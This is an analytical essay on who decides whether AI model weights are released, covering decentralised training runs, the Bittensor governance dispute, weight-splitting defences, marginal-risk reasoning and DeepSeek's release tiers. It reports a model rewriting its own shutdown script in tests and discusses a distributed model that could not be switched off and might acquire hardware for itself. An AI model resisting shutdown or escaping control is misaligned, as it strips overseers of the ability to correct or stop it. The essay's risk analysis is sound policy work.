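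He began copying in October 1969 and offered the study to senators and to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, but none of them would make it public. In 1971 he gave most of it to *The New York Times*. When a court stopped the *Times* from publishing, he gave copies to *The Washington Post*, and to others as more injunctions followed. Ellsberg puts the total at nineteen newspapers in his short account, *Pentagon Papers*. The government had to stop all of them, because Ellsberg needed only one more willing editor to continue publication. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on 30 June, and the lawyer who had argued the government's case said in 1989 that he saw no "trace of a threat to the national security" in what they published.

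Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported him.

Opinion polls give this reply some support. Gallup (2021) reports a survey from late June 1971 in which 58 per cent of Americans who had heard of the articles thought the newspapers were right to publish them, and about 30 per cent thought they were wrong. But these people already knew roughly what the papers contained. *The Polls* (1971), an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, describes a Harris survey in which 70 per cent agreed that such documents should stay unpublished if there was any doubt about national security. In the same survey, 58 per cent agreed that a democracy had to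 tell people the truth about how it got into the war. If Ellsberg had imagined a public vote, he could have predicted either result, depending on how he worded the question.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) judges such cases without counting votes. She treats leaking a democracy's secrets as wrong without a strong justification. The secrets should concern serious wrongdoing or policies that the public ought to debate, and the leaker should normally try lawful routes first and take care to limit the harm. Ellsberg has a good claim to have met these conditions. He tried the senators first, and he held back four volumes on diplomacy to avoid being accused of damaging peace negotiations. Rahul Sagar's *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* adds that leakers must identify themselves so that others can assess their judgement. Ellsberg surrendered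 and stood trial, and the judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct.

His example gives only limited support to someone who wants to release a model alone. Publishing weights does not usually expose wrongdoing, the releaser cannot easily remove the most sensitive parts, and an anonymous uploader would fail Sagar's test.

### Who gets a vote

Restricting a vote to those able to act is practical because they are often easy to identify. But if two of three capable parties favour a step that almost all of the millions of people it affects oppose, their majority doesn't seem to settle whether to take it. The restriction also favours optimists, because an organisation that considers frontier models too dangerous to build will not have one to release, and so would have no vote on whether others should release theirs.

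However, outsiders may lack the information they need, and the 2013 working paper notes that sharing it with them can amount to taking the action in question. It suggests imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. AI developers have a better option than Ellsberg had, because they can let outsiders test a hosted model before deciding whether to publish its weights.

There is also a case for denying a vote to some of those who can act. If four countries agree to abide by a vote and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth help decide what the others must do. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open.

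### When the group is a cartel

Under the heading "Empowering powerful groups", the 2013 working paper warns that the principle could make coordination easier for people who already have power. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, without deferring to the others. A footnote adds that the bosses may sincerely believe they serve the common good, in which case they might follow the principle and hold the cartel together.

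The 2016 article discusses only one concern about the principle, the historical record. It no longer mentions the cartel, and it now includes Ellsberg among the useful mavericks. In the 2013 version, his case also illustrated a point about power, because the people who would most have welcomed the leak, such as the American public, were in no position to make it.

The omitted passage anticipates the decentralist objection to restraint in AI. Suppose five companies have the only frontier models and agree that none will publish its weights without majority consent. They would probably make fewer mistaken releases, but they would also keep everyone else dependent on five suppliers, and could sincerely believe they were protecting the public. A company that broke the agreement would be the reckless optimist of the unilateralist's curse if its release harmed the public, or the boss whose departure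 breaks up the cartel if it harmed only the other four companies. The five might well disagree about whom the release harmed.

Giving the public a vote would make the arrangement fairer, but some institution would have to run the vote and enforce the result on the companies that lost. Many supporters of open weights distrust governments with that power too. Armstrong expects international negotiation to prevent a rogue aerosol programme, because talks continue until all the powerful parties accept a result, at least grudgingly. Those parties can then overrule the few weaker ones that still object. A decentralist would see this as another case of the powerful deciding for everyone else.

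## Who can start, join and stop a permissionless training run

Permissionless training lets outsiders get around a cartel of this kind by pooling their own hardware to train a rival model. The largest permissionless run so far produced Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026.

### How strangers trained Covenant-72B

Machines training the same model in a data centre exchange their changes to its weights after every batch of text. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, in this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

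Covenant AI's participants exchanged changes less often and sent far less each time. Each held a full copy of the model, and training went in rounds, which Lidin and colleagues describe:

1. Everyone starts with identical weights. Each participant trains its own copy for 30 steps on text assigned to it, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. The participant's software works out how far each weight has moved. From every block of 4,096 changes it keeps the 64 largest and rounds them heavily. It stores what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes eventually get through.
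3. The participant uploads the result, which is about 146 times smaller than the full set of changes.
4. A scoring program, the validator, picks which updates to use. Everyone downloads those, averages them and applies the average, which makes all the copies identical again.

The exchange took about 70 seconds per round, so the hardware spent 94.5 per cent of its time training.

The run paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network that hosts AI projects, called subnets, and rewards contributors in its own currency, TAO. Payment gives strangers a reason to help, but also to cheat by sending junk or copying someone else's update. In each round, the validator tests a sample of updates by measuring how much each one improves the model's predictions on small batches of text. If an update helps more with random text than with the text its sender was supposed to train on, the sender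 gets a negative score. A running ranking limits the effect of one lucky test, and the software rescales the updates so that an abnormally large one can't dominate the average.

Accounts of how many people took part differ. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, gives about 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives more than 70. The paper supports both, because the lower figure is for a single round and the higher one is for the whole run. Each round used at most 20 updates. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates and the validator accepted 16.9 of them. At least 70 different blockchain IDs contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum because an ID can change owners, but the number of people could be lower if some held several IDs.

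Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips to join. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting them costs about $50 an hour, and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which is developing a rival system for smaller machines, but the price is a real barrier.

Two earlier training runs over the internet admitted only approved participants. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 groups of machines, and Nous Research began training a larger model, Consilience. The table compares these two models with Covenant-72B and with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. The scores are percentages on three multiple-choice tests.

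| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone with the hardware | Meta |
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |
| Fragments of text | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
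| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B after training on only slightly more than half as much text. Random guessing would score 25 on MMLU, so the Consilience version in the table had learned nothing that this test measures. The scores show that a run can admit strangers and still produce a working model, but the runs differed in size, data and method, so we can't tell whether open admission helped or hurt. Clark thinks people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

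### The distance to the frontier

The thousandfold gap in computing between decentralised and frontier training was narrowing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at that scale but doubts that the networks will attract enough hardware this decade.

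It bases this on two precedents. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin miners, who work for pay, own about $30 billion of equipment, which is roughly what a gigawatt-sized data centre costs. One such data centre would be enough for a frontier run in 2025.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), of Pluralis Research, draws a more optimistic conclusion from Bitcoin's electricity use. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what the 350,000 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. Long infers that a network that pays its contributors could gather far more computing power than any company. But most of Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a model, so a training network would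 have to persuade people to buy or divert other hardware. Money is therefore a better measure than electricity, and it favours Epoch AI's more cautious estimate.

Adding participants also makes this kind of training less efficient. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 participants, each training a full copy of the model, might need six times as much computing as a data centre would for the same result.

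Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest completed run as of December 2026. Orion-100B has more parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days to save money. By then it had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. The Orion-100B run used 48 rented chips and was not yet open to outside participants. According to its *What is Agora?*, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens in September. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that Covenant-72B's old subnet planned a trillion-parameter run, but it is unclear whether that run ever started.

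Training Covenant-72B took an estimated 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token of text. That is within the range Epoch AI gave a year earlier for the largest decentralised runs. The compute used by the largest such runs therefore seems to have grown by much less than twentyfold in 2026, though a single large run could change that.

### Who decides what

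Starting a run can be cheap. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a June 2026 run that began training a 3-billion-weight model on 128 machines. Setting it up took about five minutes and cost about 5 TAO, or roughly $1,400 at April prices. Getting a large run to work is much harder. When Macrocosmos launched a permissionless 15-billion-weight run in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately, and the company spent most of the next year on smaller experiments.

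The freedom to join a training run gives contributors little influence over it once it is under way. The table compares Covenant-72B with Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained with its Agora system in May and June 2026.

| Decision | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Data and design | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admission | Anyone with a blockchain ID and the hardware | Pluralis' admission server, for up to 60 contributors at a time |
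| Whose work counts | The validator | Pluralis' own machines, which did all the averaging |
| Halting the run | Covenant AI could stop coordinating it, but participants kept full copies | Pluralis could switch off its own machines |
| Holding the weights | Every participant, and later the public | One part per contributor, all parts for Pluralis |

Covenant AI chose, prepared and hosted the training text. When fewer participants joined than planned, the company lengthened the training schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, it changed how much each round's averaged update moved the model. It then fine-tuned the model and published the weights under the Apache licence, which permits almost any use. Participants who disliked any of these decisions could withdraw their hardware.

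The validator decides whose work enters the model and who gets paid. Templar's *checkpoint one*, a report from Covenant AI's own project, explains that validators stake tokens on the blockchain to get this role. On such a network, people can therefore buy influence over a run. The validator with the largest stake, or the most trusted one, also keeps the saved versions of the model from which latecomers start.

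Pluralis kept much tighter control of its run. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, but also write that it "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The company's admission server checked each applicant's hardware, connection and software, then issued a short-lived credential that Pluralis could decline to renew. Of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full. Only Pluralis' machines handled the first and last parts of the model, so contributors could not have kept the run going without the company.

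Covenant-72B's participants were in a stronger position because each had the full weights after every round. If Covenant AI had stopped, a group of them could have continued training from the latest version, though they would have needed a new validator and probably a new source of pay.

### The Bittensor dispute

Covenant AI depended on Bittensor, a network it did not control, and left it on 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the accusations of Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare. Three people manage the shared keys for upgrading Bittensor, which the network presents as distributed governance. Dare said that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions (the new tokens that fund subnets) to Covenant AI's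 subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own channels, retiring its infrastructure, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

Steeves denied most of this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to suspend emissions. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running. The sales changed the subnets' emissions, as any purchase or sale does. He put the sales at less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrade keys.

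Covenant AI also had money at stake. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant AI sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, after announcing its exit. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* asks whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a "rug pull", in which insiders cash out and abandon a project.

Whether Steeves could change the network's rules by himself remains unsettled. But even by his own account, one investor's trades changed a training project's funding without a vote among the people supplying the hardware. Upgrades depend on three keyholders, far fewer than the 70 or more contributors to the model. Control over a permissionless run can therefore rest with whoever governs the network that pays for it.

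The dispute also showed that a developer can leave a subnet without stopping it. When Covenant AI left, the price of TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours, but the subnet continued without the company that had made it famous. Neither side could withdraw Covenant-72B because its weights were already public.

### Needing twenty instead of one

A lone enthusiast can publish weights, but pooled training needs enough people to join. Pooled training is therefore a k-of-N decision, which means it goes ahead if at least k of N parties want it.

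Suppose that N possible contributors judge a run as the deciders in the one-of-N model do, each wrongly joining a harmful one with probability p. The chance that at least k of them join is

P = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), summed from j = k to j = N

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from N. With k = 1, this gives the same result as the one-of-N formula. The table uses k = 20, the most updates that Covenant-72B combined in a round.

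| Possible contributors | Harmful run starts, V* = −1 | Harmful run starts, V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 75% |

If a training run needs twenty of 100 possible contributors, a harmful run is much less likely to go ahead. If any one of them could act alone, someone would almost certainly take a harmful step with V* = −1. An equally beneficial run, with V* = +1, would still almost always get the twenty contributors it needs.

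This protection disappears as the pool grows. At V* = −1, about 16 people in a pool of 100 misjudge the run, which is usually too few to start it, but about 159 in a pool of 1,000 do, which is enough. Even at V* = −2, the roughly 23 people in 1,000 who misjudge the run are usually enough. If the required number, k, grew with the pool, so that a run needed 200 of 1,000 people, a harmful run at V* = −1 would start less than one time in a thousand. But k depends on how much hardware the model needs, which doesn't increase when more people own suitable chips.

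Shared errors make the outcome less predictable, because many people may miss the danger together or nearly everyone may see it. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the chance of a harmful run at V* = −1 rises from 16 to about 29 per cent with 100 possible contributors, but falls to about 74 per cent with 1,000. At V* = −2 with 1,000 possible contributors, it falls from 75 to about 22 per cent.

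Bittensor's participants earn tokens, so pay probably matters more than shared errors. Someone who expects a profit may never consider V*, and a large enough reward could attract twenty participants to a run that most of them would judge harmful if they thought about it.

The number k is not fixed either. Every Covenant-72B participant had a full copy of the model, and Cruz points out that in principle one participant could do the training alone. This would take about three and a half years on the minimum hardware, based on the batch size and round length that Lidin and colleagues report, and would cost around $1.6 million at Cruz's price. A company with that much money could rent more chips and finish sooner, without asking anyone. The need for partners therefore restrains deciders of modest means much more than rich ones.

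When a training system works on smaller machines, each machine does less, so a run needs more of them (k), but far more people can afford to join (N). Macrocosmos estimates that a participant in a run like Orion-100B could rent the necessary chip for as little as $1.25 an hour. If N grows faster than k, harmful runs become easier to start.

People who object to a run can stop it by refusing to join only if too few others are willing. If a run needs 20 of 100 possible contributors, 81 must refuse to block it, and if it needs 20 of 1,000, 981 must refuse. A contributor who has second thoughts can leave, but the software is built to cope with departures and can't distinguish a protest from a failed internet connection. Covenant-72B usually had more participants than it used, and rewards drew in replacements when some left. Pluralis-8B recorded 607 departures. When many contributors quit at once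 about two-thirds of the way through, the training error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

### The no-off problem

Long calls the most serious consequence of this the "no-off problem". If a company finds that a model in its data centre is dangerous, a few people can order the machines switched off. A model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to support a model of its size. To stop it, nearly everyone would have to leave the network within a short time, and nobody could be allowed to replace them.

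However, Long expects contributors to earn a share of the money the model makes, so the more capable it is, the more they lose by leaving and the more newcomers want to join. In the worst case Long considers, the model can influence people well enough to get more hardware for itself. Long notes that this wouldn't require the model to be self-aware.

Outsiders might still be able to sabotage a training run by joining repeatedly and sending bad updates. Better checks on contributors' work keep out cheats, but they also make a run harder to stop in an emergency. If the network checks only occasionally and confiscates a deposit from anyone it catches, a government willing to lose many deposits could ruin the run. If the network could check every update almost perfectly and with little computation, sabotage would fail. Long suggests that physically disrupting communications might then be the only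 option left.

Current training runs can still be stopped. Pluralis could have ended Pluralis-8B in 2026 by turning off its own machines. Covenant-72B depended on a validator, and its participants exchanged updates through a storage service run by a single company, Cloudflare. But Avraham and colleagues want a protocol that works without central coordination. If they succeed, a company in Pluralis's position could no longer end a run by turning off its machines.

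Long still thinks that decentralised training would reduce overall risk compared with today's closed companies. One reason is that everyone could see the training data and methods, which Long says would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Publishing them would make deliberate tampering easier to detect, but it wouldn't remove that risk, because a developer can know everything that went into a model and still be surprised by what it does. Long's other main reason is that contributors would govern the model jointly, which depends on preventing any of them from taking the model away.

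### Models that nobody holds whole

In a run like Covenant-72B, any single participant can still release the model. Covenant AI published the weights, but if it had decided to keep them private, any participant who disagreed could have published their own copy. Pluralis wants to prevent this, mainly for commercial reasons. If contributors can take a copy of the model, they don't need to pay for access through the network, and the network can't reward the people who trained it.

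Agora splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each contributor only one. A patient thief could still copy every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a defence that makes stages copied at different times incompatible with each other.

Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its data by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying the result by a matrix U. At regular intervals, the system generates a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and then discards T. Because VT × T⁻¹U = VU, the whole model behaves exactly as before. But if a thief copies the first stage today and the second after several changes, the random matrices no longer cancel. To join the two copies, the thief would need the product of all the discarded matrices introduced in between. A delay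 on rejoining keeps anyone from collecting neighbouring stages before enough changes have happened.

Long and colleagues tested this on two small models, with about half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text practically as well as before. A change every 30 seconds slowed responses by about 3 per cent. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched stages by training it further required at least 60 per cent as much text as training from scratch.

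That is a considerable deterrent, but it falls short of Long's own 2024 standard, under which stealing a model must take more computing than training a new one. The defence also depends on most participants being honest and on any attacker controlling only a small share of the machines. Because copies taken at the same moment still fit together, one willing holder from each stage would be enough to assemble the model, if they could find each other and coordinate.

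Splitting the weights makes an unauthorised release much harder. Suppose a model has seven stages with 15 independent holders each, 105 people in all. If everyone held the full weights, at least one person would wrongly publish them at V* = −2 about 91 per cent of the time. With the weights split, a leak requires at least one holder in every stage to make the same mistake, which happens less than once in 5,000 times. The protection is much weaker when the harm is harder to judge. At V* = −1, every stage has at least one willing holder about 58 per cent of the time, and the only remaining obstacle is that they have to find each other.

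Splitting a model's weights among contributors makes release a joint decision only if no operator holds all the weights. Pluralis ran machines at every stage of Pluralis-8B and stored the saved versions, so it could have assembled and published the whole model without asking any of the 330 machines' owners. Splitting the weights took the decision away from contributors and left it with the company. A joint decision would also require a voting rule that a rich participant couldn't dominate by supplying most of the hardware. Long says that many participants would have to agree before anyone could alter the model, but leaves the details of the system to later work.

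People can also release a capability without releasing weights. Pluralis intends these networks to sell access to their models, so a dangerous capability could reach the public even if every stage of the model stayed secret. Contributors would then need to agree on who may use the model and for what, as well as whether to publish its weights.

One advantage of a model that exists only in pieces is that, unlike published weights, it can disappear. If everyone holding a particular stage left and nobody had a saved copy, the rest of the model would be useless. In practice, a network would keep spare copies and send newcomers to any stage short of machines, because its contributors' income would depend on the model surviving. Because the model is split among many contributors, no single contributor can release it or shut it down alone.

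## How one weight release lowers the bar for the next

Published weights can't disappear the way a divided model might, because a single complete copy is enough to preserve them. Even a very large model is easy to copy. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It fits on a two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection.

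If Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot published the model, deleted the files, people who had saved them could still share them over a peer-to-peer network, which has no central server to shut down. The files don't degrade when copied, and anyone who downloads them from an unknown source can use a short digital fingerprint to check that they match the originals.

The developer can't repair these copies either. When a software company finds a security flaw, it releases a fix, and most users install it because the flaw endangers them. A model's worst flaw may be that it helps people attack others, and anyone who wants that help will keep the old version. The developer also can't watch for misuse, as the host of a closed model can.

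### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then OpenAI no longer had sole control over the model's release. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August two recent Brown University graduates published their own reproduction, so Leahy's restraint and OpenAI's caution had delayed release by a few months at most.

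Meta lost control of its model much faster. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating. Although Meta had limited access to approved researchers, each person who received the files could decide to make them public.

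### Who could have published Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, almost forty times as many as Covenant-72B. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 896 specialised parts, called experts. The model uses only 16 of these for each fragment of text, along with two that it always uses. But a machine running it at full speed has to keep all of them in memory, and they need slightly more memory than eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have. Few individuals can run Kimi K3 at home, though a company, a university or a government agency can.

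Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares them on two tests of professional work. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one and behind only Claude Fable 5 on the other. Chinese developers had often sold access at a discount, but Moonshot did not, so the main difference between Kimi K3 and its closed rivals was that people could download it.

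Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the announcement rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. An open letter supporting open weights, signed by Microsoft and others, followed a week later. All of this happened before 27 July, while the weights were still private, and Moonshot did not need the agreement of the investors, policymakers or signatories to publish them. The reaction was mostly about competition with China, and it is not evidence of whether the release did more harm than good.

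Besides Moonshot, probably only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have made a comparable model public that month, and all three kept their strongest models closed. A larger group of developers had models that were not much weaker. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open-weight model with 375 billion weights and compares it with four larger ones from other developers (Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2). On a test of using software tools, K2-Horizon came close to Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's closed models. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba brings the total to about eleven developers, and Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, could reasonably be included too.

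This count is rough, but it matters a good deal in the one-of-N model. For a harmful release at V* = −1, the chance that at least one decider goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four independent deciders and about 87 per cent with twelve. Those figures are probably too high for the real companies, because their errors are correlated and several make money by keeping weights private. But a capability that four companies have today may be within reach of twelve next year, so the chance that someone releases it rises over time.

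The strongest open model has also come from more than one company. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a DeepSeek model from December 2025 matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on many reasoning tests, and in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took the lead in searching and browsing the web. Other companies therefore keep changing the set of available models that a developer has to consider when deciding whether to publish.

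### The marginal-risk test

Developers often defend a release by pointing to those models. On this view, what matters is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including who might attack whom and how;
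2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences already in place;
4. give evidence of what open models add, compared with closed models and older tools such as web search;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. Many studies had shown that a model could help with something harmful but had not checked whether a search engine would have helped as much.

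The test makes sense for a single release. If ten downloadable models already write equally convincing phishing emails, withholding an eleventh protects nobody and denies the model to a hospital or researcher with a good use for it. The test can also count against release, because if no available model or tool has a comparable capability, all of the new risk is added by the release.

OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because of how it compared with existing open-weight models. It found that a maliciously fine-tuned version might add slightly to what those models could do in biology, but did not substantially advance the frontier. It was reasonable for OpenAI to take the other models as given, because it could do nothing about them. But developers as a group can't do the same, because they released the models that each new release is compared with.

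### How small steps add up

Call the risk from everything already available B, and the risk after a new release R. A developer using the marginal-risk test publishes the model if R − B is no greater than some tolerance, e. R then becomes the B that the next developer uses. If n releases in a row each use up the full tolerance, the risk reaches

B + n × e

which has no upper limit. The tolerance limits the size of each step but not how many steps developers take.

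Suppose the models people can download today cause a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious attack that would not otherwise happen. Five developers each publish two models a year, and each accepts an addition of up to a quarter of a percentage point per release. If every release adds the full quarter point, the chance is 3.5 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after two. Every release stays within the limit, but the five developers might all have refused if someone had asked them at the start whether they wanted to make an attack six times as likely.

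Developers differ in their tolerance, and the most permissive one changes what the others will do. In the next example, a careful developer accepts an addition of 0.25 points and a permissive one accepts 1 point.

| Who is deciding | Risk before | Risk if it publishes | Addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 1.0% | 2.1% | 1.1 points | Withholds |
| Permissive developer | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point | Publishes |
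| Careful developer again | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1 points | Publishes |

The careful developer publishes the model it previously withheld, though it hasn't relaxed its standard or learned anything new about the model. It judges a model by how far it exceeds the strongest one available, and someone else has since raised that baseline by releasing a stronger model. This creates a ratchet, because each release raises the baseline and nobody can recall the weights to lower it again.

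Errors in estimating risk increase the risk that each release adds, because developers who underestimate that risk are more likely to publish. The next developer then counts the added risk as part of the existing risk. Even if releasing Kimi K3 was a mistake, the marginal-risk test does not require later developers to compensate by being more careful.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, warned that even if each release adds only a little risk, a long series of releases can increase risk substantially.

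Risk doesn't have to climb with each release, because defences also improve, and the steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend account for this. If better defences removed a quarter of a percentage point between releases, the chance of an attack in the first example would never rise above 1.25 per cent. Some releases help to build those defences, and the benefits of open models accumulate along with the risks. Kapoor and colleagues also proposed their test as a way of studying evidence, and developers turned the comparison into a reason to publish. A series of releases can still be harmful even if each one passes the test, but how harmful depends on how fast defences improve.

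The increases in risk may also be uneven. Suppose an attack has ten difficult stages. A model that helps with nine of them may add very little risk, because the attacker still fails at the tenth. A slightly better model that helps with all ten adds a great deal of risk, even though the two would score almost the same on most tests. A developer that judges the second model by its small lead over the first could easily miss this.

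### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, Hangzhou-based DeepSeek published a policy whose release rules include comparison with other developers' models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through their own servers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that it does this separately for each kind of risk. A model with unremarkable overall scores can therefore still be in the highest tier for cyberattacks.

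| Tier | Strength in a given area of risk | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading hosted ones | Red-line analysis, safety measures, consideration of a staged release, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

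A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek commits not to reach. DeepSeek's red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines red lines by where a model is deployed, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing, it tests the model without the filters that run on its servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a November evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40 per cent with them off. A developer that tested only its hosted service would badly underestimate how often a downloaded copy behaves this way.

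The red lines do the most to restrain the ratchet. They concern what a model could do to people, so a rival's release doesn't move them, and an L3 model too close to one stays private however many similar models other companies offer. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, DeepSeek also promises to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The marginal-risk test leaves out the cumulative contribution. If DeepSeek takes that contribution seriously, it could refuse a release that adds little on its own but comes after many others.

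However, the tier thresholds rise as stronger models are released. Suppose that on some test of hacking ability the strongest downloadable model scores 60 and the best hosted model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs neither. The rival's release has removed most of the scrutiny without making DeepSeek's model any safer. DeepSeek's own releases may have the same effect, if it includes them among the downloadable models it uses for comparison.

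The boundary of L3 can also move without anyone publishing weights. In the same example, a DeepSeek model that scores 82 is in L3 and needs a documented safety margin. It falls to L2 once a closed developer launches a hosted model that scores 90. But a hosted model's score is a poor measure of what attackers can already do, because the model's owner can filter their requests and close their accounts. An attacker might get far more help from a downloaded model that scores 82 than from a hosted one that scores 90.

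DeepSeek commits not to release any model, even in the lower tiers, whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. For an L1 model, it judges that risk using a standard evaluation, which is less likely to reveal a problem than a red-line analysis. L1 also covers every model weaker than the strongest one available to download, so each time a rival releases a stronger one, more of DeepSeek's future models fall into L1.

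Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it does not have to invite outside experts. The policy requires the people who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases, which should help. But it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. DeepSeek still decides alone, although it has made its own decision harder.

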